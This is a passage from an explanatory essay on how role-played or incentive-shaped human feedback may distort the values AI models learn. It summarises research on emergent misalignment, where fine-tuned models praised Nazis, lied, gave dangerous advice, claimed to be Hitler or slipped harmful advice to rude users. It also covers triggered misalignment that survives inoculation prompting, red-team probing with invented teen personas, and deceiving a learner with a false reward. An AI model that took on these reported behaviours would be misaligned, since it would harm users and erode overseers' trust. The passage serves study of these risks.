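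Asia suspects that the company used these conversations to train AI companions, but the company never confirmed it. His testimony is therefore strong evidence about the work but only weak evidence about what any model learned from it. If the company did use his messages as demonstrations, a companion learned to express devotion from a man who thought faking it was wrong. He chose the words himself, but under pressure to keep the customer paying.

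The role also began to change him. When the platform checked that its workers were human, he caught himself insisting that he was a real woman. After months in a role, a worker may no longer know how they would have responded without it, and the rough test for performed feedback depends on knowing that.

### How people choose when nothing is at stake

These cases show a role can override a person's values, but not how much people's choices shift just because they know a situation is pretend. Psychologists and economists have measured that shift, though usually in people answering as themselves rather than as a character.

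*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) reports an experiment that staged a moral dilemma with live mice. Each participant faced two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse, and was told that the five were about to get a painful electric shock. Pressing a button would send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse was shocked, but the participants did not know that. Of those who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button. Of another group, who only imagined the situation from a written description, 66% said they would.

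Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a choice made 84% of the time implies a gap of about 1.66 between the two options' scores, and one made 66% of the time implies a gap of about 0.66. Imagining the dilemma therefore shifted the apparent preference by about one point. The majority choice stayed the same here, but on a question where 70% of people would really act, the same shift would leave only about 46% saying they would, and a reward model trained on those answers would learn the opposite of what most people do.

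Bostyn and his co-authors drew a stronger conclusion, that answers to standard hypothetical dilemmas do not predict what a person will really do. Participants' answers to a set of these dilemmas predicted choices about imaginary mice but not about real ones. Evans and Brandt objected in a 2019 commentary that finding a significant relationship in one group but not in the other does not show that the two relationships differ. The standard dilemmas also mostly concern human deaths, so a poor match with decisions about mice might be due more to the change of victim than to pretence. This dispute does not affect the difference between 84% and 66%.

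*What We Say and What We Do* (FeldmanHall et al., 2012) also found a gap when people could keep more money by letting someone else receive painful shocks. They were more willing to do so for real than their hypothetical answers suggested. In both experiments, hypothetical answers overstated people's reluctance to cause harm. But the gap shrank as the researchers added detail to the imaginary situation, so detailed role-play may be a better guide to behaviour than a bare question.

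The equivalent problem with money is that people say they would pay more than they actually do, which economists call hypothetical bias. Estimates of its size have fallen over the years. A 2001 meta-analysis by List and Gallet found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about 3. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) included only studies that used the same method for real and imaginary payments. Across 83 comparisons from 28 studies, the median ratio of imaginary to real payments was 1.35, and a few very large ratios pulled up the average. *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) put the average overstatement for consumer goods at 21%.

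If everyone exaggerated everything by 21%, a reward model would barely be affected, because the order of people's preferences would stay the same. Uneven exaggeration is more harmful because it can change that order. Murphy and colleagues found weak evidence that the bias is larger for public goods, such as a cleaner river, than for things people buy for themselves. Suppose someone would really pay $10 towards the river and $12 for a shirt. If they double the first figure and add a fifth to the second, they will report $20 and $14.40, and the river will appear to matter more to them than the shirt. Similarly, a person pretending to be a user might favour the answer that recommends the charitable or responsible course, because they don't have to follow it themselves.

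Developers usually ask people for choices, but it isn't clear whether this reduces the problem. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a price, but Schmidt and Bijmolt found more bias when researchers inferred a price from choices than when they asked for one directly.

### Acted emotion and rehearsed patients

Researchers can directly compare acted and spontaneous vocal sounds. For *Perceptual and Acoustic Differences Between Authentic and Acted Nonverbal Emotional Vocalizations*, Anikin and Lima (2018) collected screams, laughs, groans and similar sounds from real life and from actors. They played 139 of each to 154 listeners, who told them apart 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The differences were greatest for anger, fear, pleasure and triumph, and fairly small for amusement, disgust and sadness.

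Developers have no simple way to correct for this. In Anikin and Lima's recordings, the authentic sounds had higher and more variable pitch. But when Jürgens, Hammerschmidt and Fischer (2011), in *Authentic and Play-Acted Vocal Emotion Expressions Reveal Acoustic Differences*, compared emotional speech from radio recordings with actors' versions of it, the acted speech varied more in pitch. They had expected the actors to sound more worked up, but did not find this. To make acted recordings sound natural, a developer would need to know which emotion the actor was playing and whether the actor expressed it in words or in screams.

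These experiments don't show that actors teach false values. A voice model could copy the slightly theatrical tremor in an actor's angry voice without learning anything wrong about when to be angry. Values are involved in deciding to sound hurt or soothing in response to what the other person has said. In an improvised scene, the actor makes that decision for a character, and the experiments did not compare such decisions with the actor's own.

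Counselling is closer to the conversations people have with chatbots. *Correspondence of Motivational Interviewing Adherence and Competence Ratings in Real and Role-Played Client Sessions* (Decker, Carroll and colleagues, 2013) studied 91 clinicians who were learning a method for helping clients find their own reasons to change. Each clinician recorded sessions with real clients and with people playing clients, and raters scored the clinician's technique. A clinician's score in one setting barely predicted their score in the other, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. At several points in the study, the clinicians followed the method more closely in role-play than with real clients, by around 0.4 standard deviations.

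The clients differed even more. Real clients began the session more motivated than role-played ones (by 1.09 standard deviations), got on better with the clinician (0.72) and wandered off the subject more often (0.70). Some of this presumably reflects the parts the role-players were given. But a chatbot trained only on role-played clients would be trained on people who were more resistant and digressed less than real clients do.

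Medical professionals also behave differently in an exercise than in practice. In *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care for Childhood Diarrhea and Pneumonia in Rural India*, Mohanan and colleagues (2015) asked health workers how they would treat a sick child described in a written case, and also sent them actors posing as worried parents. The workers recommended oral rehydration salts, a cheap and effective treatment for diarrhoea, far less often to the actors than in the written exercise. Because the workers didn't know the parents were actors, the role-play showed how they ordinarily behaved.

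A developer might reasonably prefer what the health workers wrote in the exercise, even though it is a less accurate record of what they do. People who know they are demonstrating tend to show how they think the job should be done, without the fatigue and hurry of real work. That makes the exercise a better source for a model that is supposed to treat children properly, which counts against the idea that feedback is better the closer it comes to unperformed behaviour.

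### Situations that ordinary use rarely provides

Role-play can also produce conversations that developers need but seldom get from users. DeepMind's researchers used it partly because their starting model rarely said anything harmful unprovoked. If a model fails dangerously in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations, collecting 1,000 examples would take ten million conversations. Collecting them through attacks would take fewer than 3,000 attempts at the 35% success rate that Anthropic's crowdworkers reported.

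Waiting for real cases can also be indefensible when children could be hurt in the meantime. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) describes a study in which campaigners against online hate posed as three invented 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Each persona followed a list of 20 prompts, and about half the replies were harmful. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) makes the same case for simulated attacks in general, because they let companies find weaknesses before criminals do. It also cautions that a higher count of harmful replies may only mean that a company has tested more, so the rates from such exercises do not estimate how often real users are harmed.

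Meta has used the method on a large scale. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, drawing on an investigation by *WIRED*, describes hundreds of contractors who opened accounts as under-18s on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. One round involved more than 45,000 prompts. *WIRED* also reviewed a separate spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts, many written as if by a child in crisis, such as a pregnant 13-year-old asking where to buy pills. Meta denies training its own models on the results, so the role-play here was for testing.

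A contractor who invents a pregnant 13-year-old supplies a situation, and a doctor or a parent could still say sincerely what the chatbot ought to tell her. Only the prompt would then be performed, and the values in training would come from whoever wrote or judged the reply. But adults may misjudge how frightened teenagers write. If real teenagers only hint at a pregnancy, or mention it in the middle of a message about homework, a model that responds well to the invented girl could fail to notice that a real one needs help. Samples of ordinary conversations would help developers catch this, even if some of the training examples were still invented.

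A role can even make people more candid. Fisher (1993), in *Social Desirability Bias and the Validity of Indirect Questioning*, compared asking people for their own views with asking what other people would think. When an honest answer might look bad, people were less likely to give a flattering one if asked indirectly, apparently because speaking for someone else let them express opinions they didn't want to admit were their own. On neutral subjects, the indirect question made no significant difference.

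A contractor who plays a jealous husband might likewise reveal more about jealousy than they would when speaking as themselves. But they might also be repeating what they have seen jealous husbands do on television, and the transcript would look the same. Fisher could check for candour because it should affect answers on embarrassing subjects but not on neutral ones. A developer could similarly ask the same people to respond both in character and as themselves, on sensitive and ordinary topics. If the two sets of answers differed only on the sensitive topics, that would suggest that the role had made them more candid, though a stereotype of how such a character talks could produce a similar pattern.

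## What a learner infers from behaviour put on for it

People sometimes perform in order to teach. A cook handling raw chicken might usually just rinse their hands, but wash them slowly and in full view when a beginner is watching, so that the beginner notices that raw meat is a hazard. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar example to distinguish doing a task from showing someone how to do it. The slow wash is performed, because the cook would not bother with it when alone, but it shows the beginner more about what the cook cares about than a quick rinse would.

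According to the argument for ordinary use, a learner that doesn't correct for performance ends up with values the person does not hold. The cook's slow wash looks like a counterexample. It is a pedagogic demonstration, which is behaviour someone chooses to teach an observer what they value, not just to obtain it. Whether it misleads the learner depends on what the learner treats it as evidence of.

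### Doing, observing and showing

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards: a learner watches someone act and infers the reward function they were pursuing. This requires an assumption about how people act on their rewards. Ho and colleagues use a standard one, that people usually take the better action but sometimes slip:

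P_doing(a | s, R) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ)

Here s is the situation, a is the action and R is the reward function. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if they take that action and then act as well as possible, and the sum runs over all the actions open to them. λ measures how noisy their choices are. When it is close to 0 they nearly always take the best action, and when it is very large they act almost at random. With two actions and λ = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so a standard reward model interprets a rater's click the same way inverse reinforcement learning interprets a step across a room.

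The probability of a whole path j is the product of the probabilities of its steps. An observer who sees the path can then work out how likely each reward function is, using Bayes' rule:

P_observing(R | j) = P_doing(j | R) P(R) / Σ P_doing(j | R′) P(R′)

P(R) is how likely the observer thought reward function R was before seeing the path. Ho and colleagues give every candidate the same P(R), so the observer favours whichever reward function makes the path most likely.

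A teacher can anticipate this calculation and choose a path that will lead the observer to the right answer:

P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ P_observing(R | j′)^α

The sum now runs over the paths the teacher could have taken, and α sets how strongly the teacher favours the informative ones. Ho and colleagues illustrate the idea with even numbers. Someone who picks examples at random is as likely to produce 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202, but a good teacher would choose the second set, because a learner who saw the first might think "even number" just means 2.

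### Two experiments on a grid

Ho and colleagues recruited 60 crowdworkers for each of two experiments and excluded three in total because of missing data. In the first experiment, the reward was at one of three places on a small grid, and the crowdworker knew which. One group earned a bonus for reaching it. The other group's bonus depended on how well a partner, who did not know where the reward was, did after seeing their route.

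The second group tended to choose routes that made the goal clear early, although they had no real need to, since any route that ends at the reward shows where it is. For example, if the reward was in the top right corner and another possible goal was in the bottom right, going up first and then across was clearer. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people who were showing took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. The model had not predicted that people who were showing would also swerve more often on the way to the third goal.

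The second experiment used coloured tiles. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or dangerous, which made eight possible combinations, and a dangerous tile took away two points. Ho and colleagues told all participants which colours were safe. They also told one group that another person would watch them and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to the participant's own bonus.

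People who were only doing the task went fairly directly to the goal. People demonstrating it walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and returned to tiles they had already visited an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. Despite these detours, they earned about as many points on the grid.

Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to an existing inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumed that people were simply doing the task. The algorithm made no correction for performance, but it recovered the true rewards more accurately from the people who were showing than from those who were only doing the task.

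The researchers helped the algorithm by not letting it assign a positive value to any tile except the goal, so it could infer from the loops only that those colours were harmless. Without that limit, it might have inferred that people enjoy walking on purple tiles. The participants were also conveying rewards that the researchers had given them. The experiment therefore measured how well people can communicate a value, which an actor might do just as well for a value they find repellent.

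### Literal and pedagogic learners

If people are teaching, a learner could presumably do even better by taking that into account. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when the learner is wrong about whether people are teaching. They call someone who just pursues what they want literal, and someone who chooses behaviour that will inform a literal learner pedagogic. A literal learner assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic learner assumes the person is pedagogic.

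Suppose a robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is fine, and it thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. It sees someone keep to the pavement. A literal person would always do this if grass were forbidden, and half the time if grass were allowed, since they would then have no reason to prefer either route. For a literal learner, the probability that grass is allowed is therefore

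(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3

A pedagogic person would always walk on the grass if it were allowed, in order to make the point. A pedagogic learner that sees someone on the pavement therefore puts the probability at

(½ × 0) / (½ × 0 + ½ × 1) = 0

If the person is teaching, 0 is correct and the literal learner is not confident enough. If the person was just walking home, the pedagogic learner is certain of something that may well be false. Both learners would guess that grass is forbidden, but the literal one would still have a reason to ask before taking a long detour.

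Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic human, R₀ and R₁ for the literal and pedagogic learner, and U for how well a pair does, measured for instance by how accurate the learner's guess is. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

Each inequality has a one-line proof. R₁ is by definition the best possible learner for H₁, so R₀ cannot do better with H₁. H₁ chooses behaviour to help R₀, so R₀ does at least as well with H₁ as with H₀. R₀ is the best possible learner for H₀, so R₁ cannot do better with H₀. The proof holds for any task, so a learner that wrongly takes a teacher literally always does at least as well as one that wrongly takes a literal person for a teacher.

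The ranking still puts a pedagogic learner with a pedagogic human at the top. But when Milli and Dragan tested it on the coloured-tile data, the literal learner did slightly better than the pedagogic one, even with people who were trying to teach. The difference was not statistically significant, so the safe reading is that the literal learner did at least as well. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic learner did significantly worse with literal people than the literal learner did with teachers.

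Part of the reason seems to be that some people who set out to teach do not do it. The pedagogic model described only 70% of these people better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. But a pedagogic learner with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

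A more accurate model of how people teach does not always help a learner infer their values. Milli and Dragan tried a blend of the literal and pedagogic models, which predicted the teachers' behaviour far better but did not improve the learner's guesses. They also constructed a small example in which the model that predicts behaviour better infers values worse. Three people hold one value, six hold another, and a third of each group behave in a way that fits either value. The accurate model gets these proportions right, but the learner also assumes that the two values are equally common, so it considers both equally likely when behaviour is ambiguous. The inaccurate model exaggerates how often the larger group behaves ambiguously. This happens to offset the learner's mistaken assumption by pushing it towards the larger group, where most of the ambiguous cases belong. If the learner had the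 true frequency of each value, the accurate model would again produce better inferences, but developers seldom have this information about their raters.

A standard reward model is a literal learner, so these results partly support using it. Not correcting for performance is a safe default when raters may or may not be teaching, and when they are, the model can learn more from them than from people who aren't teaching.

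### Teachers who want something else

The defence assumes that the person wants the learner to succeed. In the proof, U is a single score that both parties try to raise, and in the grid experiments the bonus gave the crowdworkers a reason to raise it. Without a shared goal, the middle inequality can fail. A rater who wants payment may choose whatever gets the task approved, and an improviser may choose the line that gets a laugh. The learner may learn nothing from either choice about what the person values.

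A person could also use the formula for showing to deceive the learner. To make it believe in a false reward function R′, they only have to replace the true reward function with R′ in the formula and pick the path that best supports it. They can deceive the learner more convincingly if they understand how it draws conclusions.

Good teaching can also fail if the learner copies behaviour without inferring a goal. The algorithm in the grid experiment inferred from the loops that purple was safe, and could then have planned a direct route across a new grid. A system that imitated the same paths would have learned to walk in circles. Experiments since 2025 suggest that language models draw conclusions about the performer as well as reproducing the performance, even though developers train them to imitate demonstrations.

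### The assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic propose a theory of what language models learn from demonstrations, crediting the basic idea to many earlier writers. They argue that a model that learns to predict text learns to simulate the people and characters who produce it, and that further training then selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant, the character users talk to.

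On this theory, a training example is evidence about the Assistant. If the example pairs a prompt x with a reply y, training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x. This closely resembles the observer's calculation in inverse reinforcement learning, with characters in place of reward functions:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

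Performed feedback therefore carries a risk that would be absent if the learner simply copied behaviour. A developer that wants a chatbot to keep its hidden instructions private could train it to answer "I don't know" or "I can't say" when users ask about them. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie, and Marks and colleagues predict that training on it would produce a persona more willing to lie. They also worry that if a chatbot is trained to deny that it deserves moral consideration, the model might conclude that the Assistant believes otherwise and is hiding it. Likewise, if a company scripts relentless cheerfulness for its demonstrators, the resulting character might be cheerful or might only pretend to be.

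Some odd behaviour fits the theory well. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer, which makes sense if it was drawing on human characters. Researchers have also found similar internal patterns when a model reads about a character with some trait and when its Assistant displays that trait. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. TIME (2026) reports that Murray Shanahan, a professor of AI at Imperial College London, accepts the basic framework but worries somewhat that it is too human-centric.

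The writer and programmer nostalgebraist (2025) argues in *the void* that if the Assistant is a character, nobody wrote it properly. When researchers first asked language models to continue conversations with a helpful AI, no such AI existed, so the models' training data contained nothing about how one behaves. Developers supplied a thin description and some examples. Marks and colleagues mention a version from 2021 that relied on fourteen sample conversations. The model had to fill in the rest of the character. Later models could draw on what people had written about earlier chatbots, including fears about dangerous ones.

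A contractor who writes the Assistant's lines is playing a character rather than speaking as themselves, but the character is barely defined, so they have to improvise. This complicates the idea that a demonstration misreports its author's values. Wherever the contractor leaves a gap, the model's values may come from science fiction or from another company's chatbot.

In a comment on the essay, a reader called evhub doubted that such stray influences matter much. If a model could become either a good persona or a bad one, evhub argued, writing about dangerous AI might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four, but the developer's training would shift them far more. Another reader replied that many characters would behave equally well in training, including some that were only pretending to be good, so the earlier text could still determine which of them the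 model becomes. That reply is plausible, but it needs evidence about how models behave in situations their training did not cover.

### Insecure code and a reason for writing it

The best evidence comes from 2025, when Betley and colleagues trained models on examples in which an assistant answers ordinary programming requests with code that contains security holes, and doesn't mention them. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. One of them, Owain Evans, told TIME that the resulting personality was "like a cartoon villain". According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen model built for programming.

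In a control relevant to pretence, Betley and colleagues also kept the assistant's insecure code the same but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version showed no broad misalignment. If models merely copied what the assistant wrote, both versions should have had the same effect.

Under the persona selection model, the difference comes from what the code implies about its author. Suppose a model initially assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious. A malicious programmer might insert a security hole half the time, and a well-meaning one might leave a hole by mistake one time in 100. A single example of a hole then raises the probability of malice from 1% to about 34%. If the user has asked for the hole, both programmers might comply nine times in ten, and the probability stays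 at 1%. Real training does not follow Bayes' rule this neatly, but the calculation shows why a reason for the behaviour could make so much difference.

Developers now use this effect deliberately. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to training examples so that bad behaviour looks like something the assistant was asked to do. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praising real bullying teaches them to bully. Anthropic has used the method in training its production models.

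When the reason for a behaviour is visible, language models can draw a different conclusion from the same words, so the claim that learners do not correct for performance is too strong for them. But the correction has turned out to be less complete than it first appeared.

### When the frame comes back

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the educational version of the insecure code and asked it the eight open-ended questions researchers usually use to detect emergent misalignment, such as how to make a quick buck. The model behaved well. When they wrapped the same questions in text about preparing materials for a class, with a note that the answer would contain no deliberate errors, an average of 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. A model trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording, so the classroom wording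 was not enough to cause the problem on its own. GPT-4o was much less affected, at 0.3%.

Inoculation prompting had a similar flaw. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 harmless-looking questions and answers that match facts about Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each of the 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. Without inoculation, the models said they were Hitler in 31% of replies when a question used that format. When the researchers added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, nine of the ten models did so rarely or never. But when the same instruction preceded the question in testing, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Some models also claimed to be Hitler after an instruction to be funny when role-playing, and even after one that told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

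The results varied greatly between training runs. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, and the behaviour came back only with instructions very close to the original. Training the model on its own answers also helped. In another experiment, on deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers gave misaligned replies about 12% of the time when the researchers repeated the inoculation prompt, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers.

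These models seem to have learned something like a rule to behave a certain way when the text has certain features. Labelling role-played conversations as role-play might therefore keep the values expressed in them out of a chatbot's ordinary answers, but those values could still appear whenever a user mentions role-play. Users often do, so the label could be a poor way to contain behaviour that a developer does not want.

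Diluting the bad examples with good ones hid the behaviour in much the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish and contained poison and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A developer who mixes performed feedback with plenty of sincere feedback, and then tests the model only on ordinary questions, could miss such a problem.

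The format of the examples also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared training data with the same meaning in two forms, requests for advice and code to complete. The advice caused significantly more misalignment on the usual questions, which it resembles more closely than the code does. Role-played chat closely resembles real chat, so its effects may carry over to real chat more readily than those of insecure code.

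### Characters in stories

Fiction should make it clear that behaviour is performed, since a novelist who writes a murderer's lines is not confessing to anything. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests whether a fictional frame keeps a model from adopting a character's behaviour. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one human character asks another for advice. In most of the stories, the adviser is helpful throughout. In 100 stories (1.7%), the person asking turns rude, and the adviser responds by slipping harmful suggestions into friendly-sounding advice. In every training example, the user had asked for a story and the assistant had written one, so nothing suggested that the assistant itself behaved this way.

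The trained model then talked to simulated users about everyday problems that did not appear in the stories. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it partway through, and in none where the user was polite. For example, after a rude message about a tripping kitchen circuit breaker, a model trained this way recommended bypassing the breaker. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

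Another experiment comes closer to the situation of a paid rater who hides their feelings. Every adviser in these stories gives good advice about spreadsheets and comforts people well, but the narration hints that they dislike one of the two tasks. Their fingers pause over the keys, say, when someone mentions a spreadsheet. They never state a preference. After training, the researchers asked the model Kimi-K2.6 to choose between spreadsheet tasks and emotional support tasks:

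| Stories used in training | Chose the spreadsheet task |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Advisers with no hinted preference | 43% |
| Advisers who seem to like spreadsheets | 66% |
| Advisers who seem to dislike spreadsheets | 16% |

The model picked up the attitude behind the performance, even though the performance was flawless. The preference also spread to tasks outside the stories. For example, models whose advisers liked spreadsheets became keener on logic puzzles. A bored contractor's transcript has no narrator to describe physical signs of boredom, so a model could pick up the boredom only if it affected the words. Still, a model can acquire a preference that a person never states.

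The researchers also found that the Assistant picks up more behaviour from characters who resemble it. They gave helpful and dismissive advisers different harmless quirks, such as talking about bees or crows when told not to do something. The model adopted the helpful advisers' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive advisers' quirk in about 10%. When the researchers instructed the model to be dismissive, the pattern reversed, so it had learned both quirks and tied each to a type of character. The gap was smaller when the quirks belonged to advisers and to polite people asking for help, at about 30% and 20%.

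If role-played chat works the same way, a contractor who plays a hostile villain may do less harm than one who plays a kindly adviser with a bad habit. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some indirect support. Models trained to play an evil, a sycophantic or a fabricating character in one subject area carried the trait into others, but the evil character carried over more weakly than the other two. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy, is also a more likely fault in an actor trying to be pleasant.

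*Story Imprinting* presents these results as a complication for the persona selection model. A story about two people in an office gives no direct evidence about the Assistant, and the model is unlikely to have already learned a persona that habitually mentions bees. The researchers suggest instead that the model links a behaviour to a type of situation and repeats it when its internal representation of a conversation is similar enough. On either account, presenting a text as fiction does not reliably stop the model from showing a character's traits outside the fiction. How much this matters in practice is less certain, because the stories were artificial and repetitive, and developers mix fiction with a great deal of other text. Simple triggered behaviour persisted when ordinary chat data was mixed in, but in a model without assistant training, the preference for similar characters became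 much weaker when the researchers added text like that used to train models from scratch.

### Raters' nationality in neutral ratings

Raters might also pass on values without playing a role, because their background affects which replies they like. Cloud and colleagues showed that something similar can happen between models. A model that favoured owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to favour owls too, even though the researchers had filtered out anything with an obvious meaning.

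Researchers at Stanford looked for a human equivalent in the PRISM ratings, using only the conversations that had no set topic. They extracted about 600 pairs of replies for each of four countries (the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico), with the rater's favourite marked, and used DPO to train a separate copy of a small Qwen model on each country's choices. They then compared the four models' answers with public opinion, using an international set of 2,556 survey questions.

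All four models matched American and British opinion more closely (about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1) than Chilean and Mexican opinion (0.70 to 0.72). If the ratings had passed on national values, each model should have matched its own country best. The American and British models seemed to do slightly better on their home countries and the other two slightly worse on theirs, but none of these differences was statistically reliable. The model trained on British choices matched Chilean opinion a little better than the one trained on Chilean choices.

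The ratings slightly affected the models' style. The American model used more colons and the British model asked more questions. But a classifier told their writing apart only 53% of the time, and its accuracy varied so much between tests that it may have been no better than chance.

This is weak evidence that raters' values don't pass into the models. They had only half a billion parameters and were trained on only 600 pairs, and the survey covered fewer questions for Chile and Mexico. The test also provides little evidence about performed feedback, since PRISM's raters were answering as themselves. It does suggest that feedback can be sincere and still reveal little about the rater's values. An honest preference for one pasta recipe over another may reveal almost nothing about someone's politics, which fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding about replies that express nearly the same values.

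## Pay, instructions and the rater's role

Pay distorts a rating only if it depends on the rater's answer, or if the rater believes it does. A company might not tell raters how it judges their work, so even someone on an hourly wage may fear losing the next contract for giving unusual answers.

Different ways of paying raters favour different answers. Paying per comparison rewards speed, so it favours the reply that is quickest to choose, perhaps the first on the screen or one that looks thorough at a glance. A bonus for agreeing with other raters favours the answer most people seem likely to give, so a rater with an unusual view loses money by stating it. Some companies mix in test items whose answers they have already decided. If raters can't tell which items are tests, the safest policy is to answer every item as they think the company would. If a client can reject the work, raters have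 a reason to guess what the client wants. Any of these rewards might also tempt a rater to hand the job to a language model.

This matters only when the favoured answer differs from the rater's own. The two will usually match when one reply is plainly better.

### Two motives behind one choice

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what happens then. Suppose a rater chooses reply A with probability

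P(A) = σ(s·Δu + m·Δg)

Δu is how much more the rater likes A than B, and Δg is how much more they think the company wants A than B. The weights s and m set how strongly the rater acts on each. Suppose the rater likes A more by 1 but believes the company wants B more by 1, so Δu = 1 and Δg = −1. With s = 1 and m = 0, the rater ignores the company and picks A 73% of the time. If m rises to 2, they pick A only 27% of the time, and a reward model trained on their choices learns the exact reverse of their preference. With m = 1, the two motives cancel out and the rater picks A 50% of the time, as someone with no preference would.

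A developer can estimate only the sum of the two terms from raters' choices alone. To separate them, it could change what raters think it wants. Suppose it tells half of a group of similar raters that it favours A and the other half that it favours B, and the first half then picks A 95% of the time and the second half 27%. As log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), these are about 3 and −1. Their average, 1, is the raters' own preference (s·Δu), and half the difference between them, 2, is m. The method assumes that raters believe what the developer tells them and respond equally strongly to either message.

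A developer could also pay the same people a flat rate for some comparisons and according to approval for others. That would measure only the extra effect of the payment rule, because some people try to please a client whatever the rule. It would be cheaper to ask each rater which reply they prefer and which one they think the company wants. Where the two answers match, m does little harm.

### Experiments on pay and approval

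Higher pay does not by itself seem to make people work better. In two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, Mason and Watts (2009) found that it led people to do more work but not better work. People who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others. The payment scheme made more difference, as a quota system produced better work for less money than paying for each piece.

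Bonuses for quality have mixed effects. According to *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, the size of the bonus alone changed neither quality nor effort, but changing the size between two similar tasks affected both. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) found that bonuses raised quality on some tasks.

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, compared social and financial ways of motivating online workers to do content analysis. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, a set of slides on the experiment, lists 14 schemes, from a personal appeal with a photo to a fine for disagreeing with other workers. According to the main result quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), workers in the control group gave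 2.08 correct answers on average. The fine for disagreement and a "Bayesian truth serum", which rewards answers for being surprisingly common, each added almost half a correct answer to that average. The social and psychological appeals had no measurable effect.

The fine for disagreeing worked because the questions had correct answers, which careful workers tend to find, so agreement was a sign of care. But careful people disagree about which of two replies on euthanasia is better, and fining them for it would push the minority to misreport their views. The result therefore does not show that companies should fine raters for disagreeing. The experiments on pay measured the quality of the work, which can improve without raters becoming more sincere.

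People also try to please without being paid for it. Participants in an experiment often guess what the researchers hope to see and then do it, which economists call an experimenter demand effect. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth measured this in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018) with much the same design as the one that separates s from m. In 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, they told some participants that they wanted or expected high answers and told others the opposite. When they only stated an expectation, the two groups' answers differed by only about 0.13 standard deviations on average. When they said that participants would be doing them a favour by answering that way, the gap was about 0.6. Rating guidelines are closer to this open request than to a stated expectation, and a client who controls a rater's future work has more influence than a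 researcher the participant will never meet.

Fieldwork suggests that deference can become part of the job. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang studied people who label images for clients at two companies, in Argentina and Bulgaria. Clients and managers set the categories, and the workers largely took for granted that these were the right ones. The study covered images, not chatbot replies, and it doesn't estimate anything like m. But it suggests that workers who defer may not feel dishonest, because they may think they are doing the job well.

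### Paying for opinions that nobody can check

A company can't mark an opinion right or wrong, so it is hard to reward raters for taking care. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who considers each comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. The usual check is for an expert to judge a sample of the same comparisons. In the model, the rater and the expert agree with probability

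(1 + cη)/2

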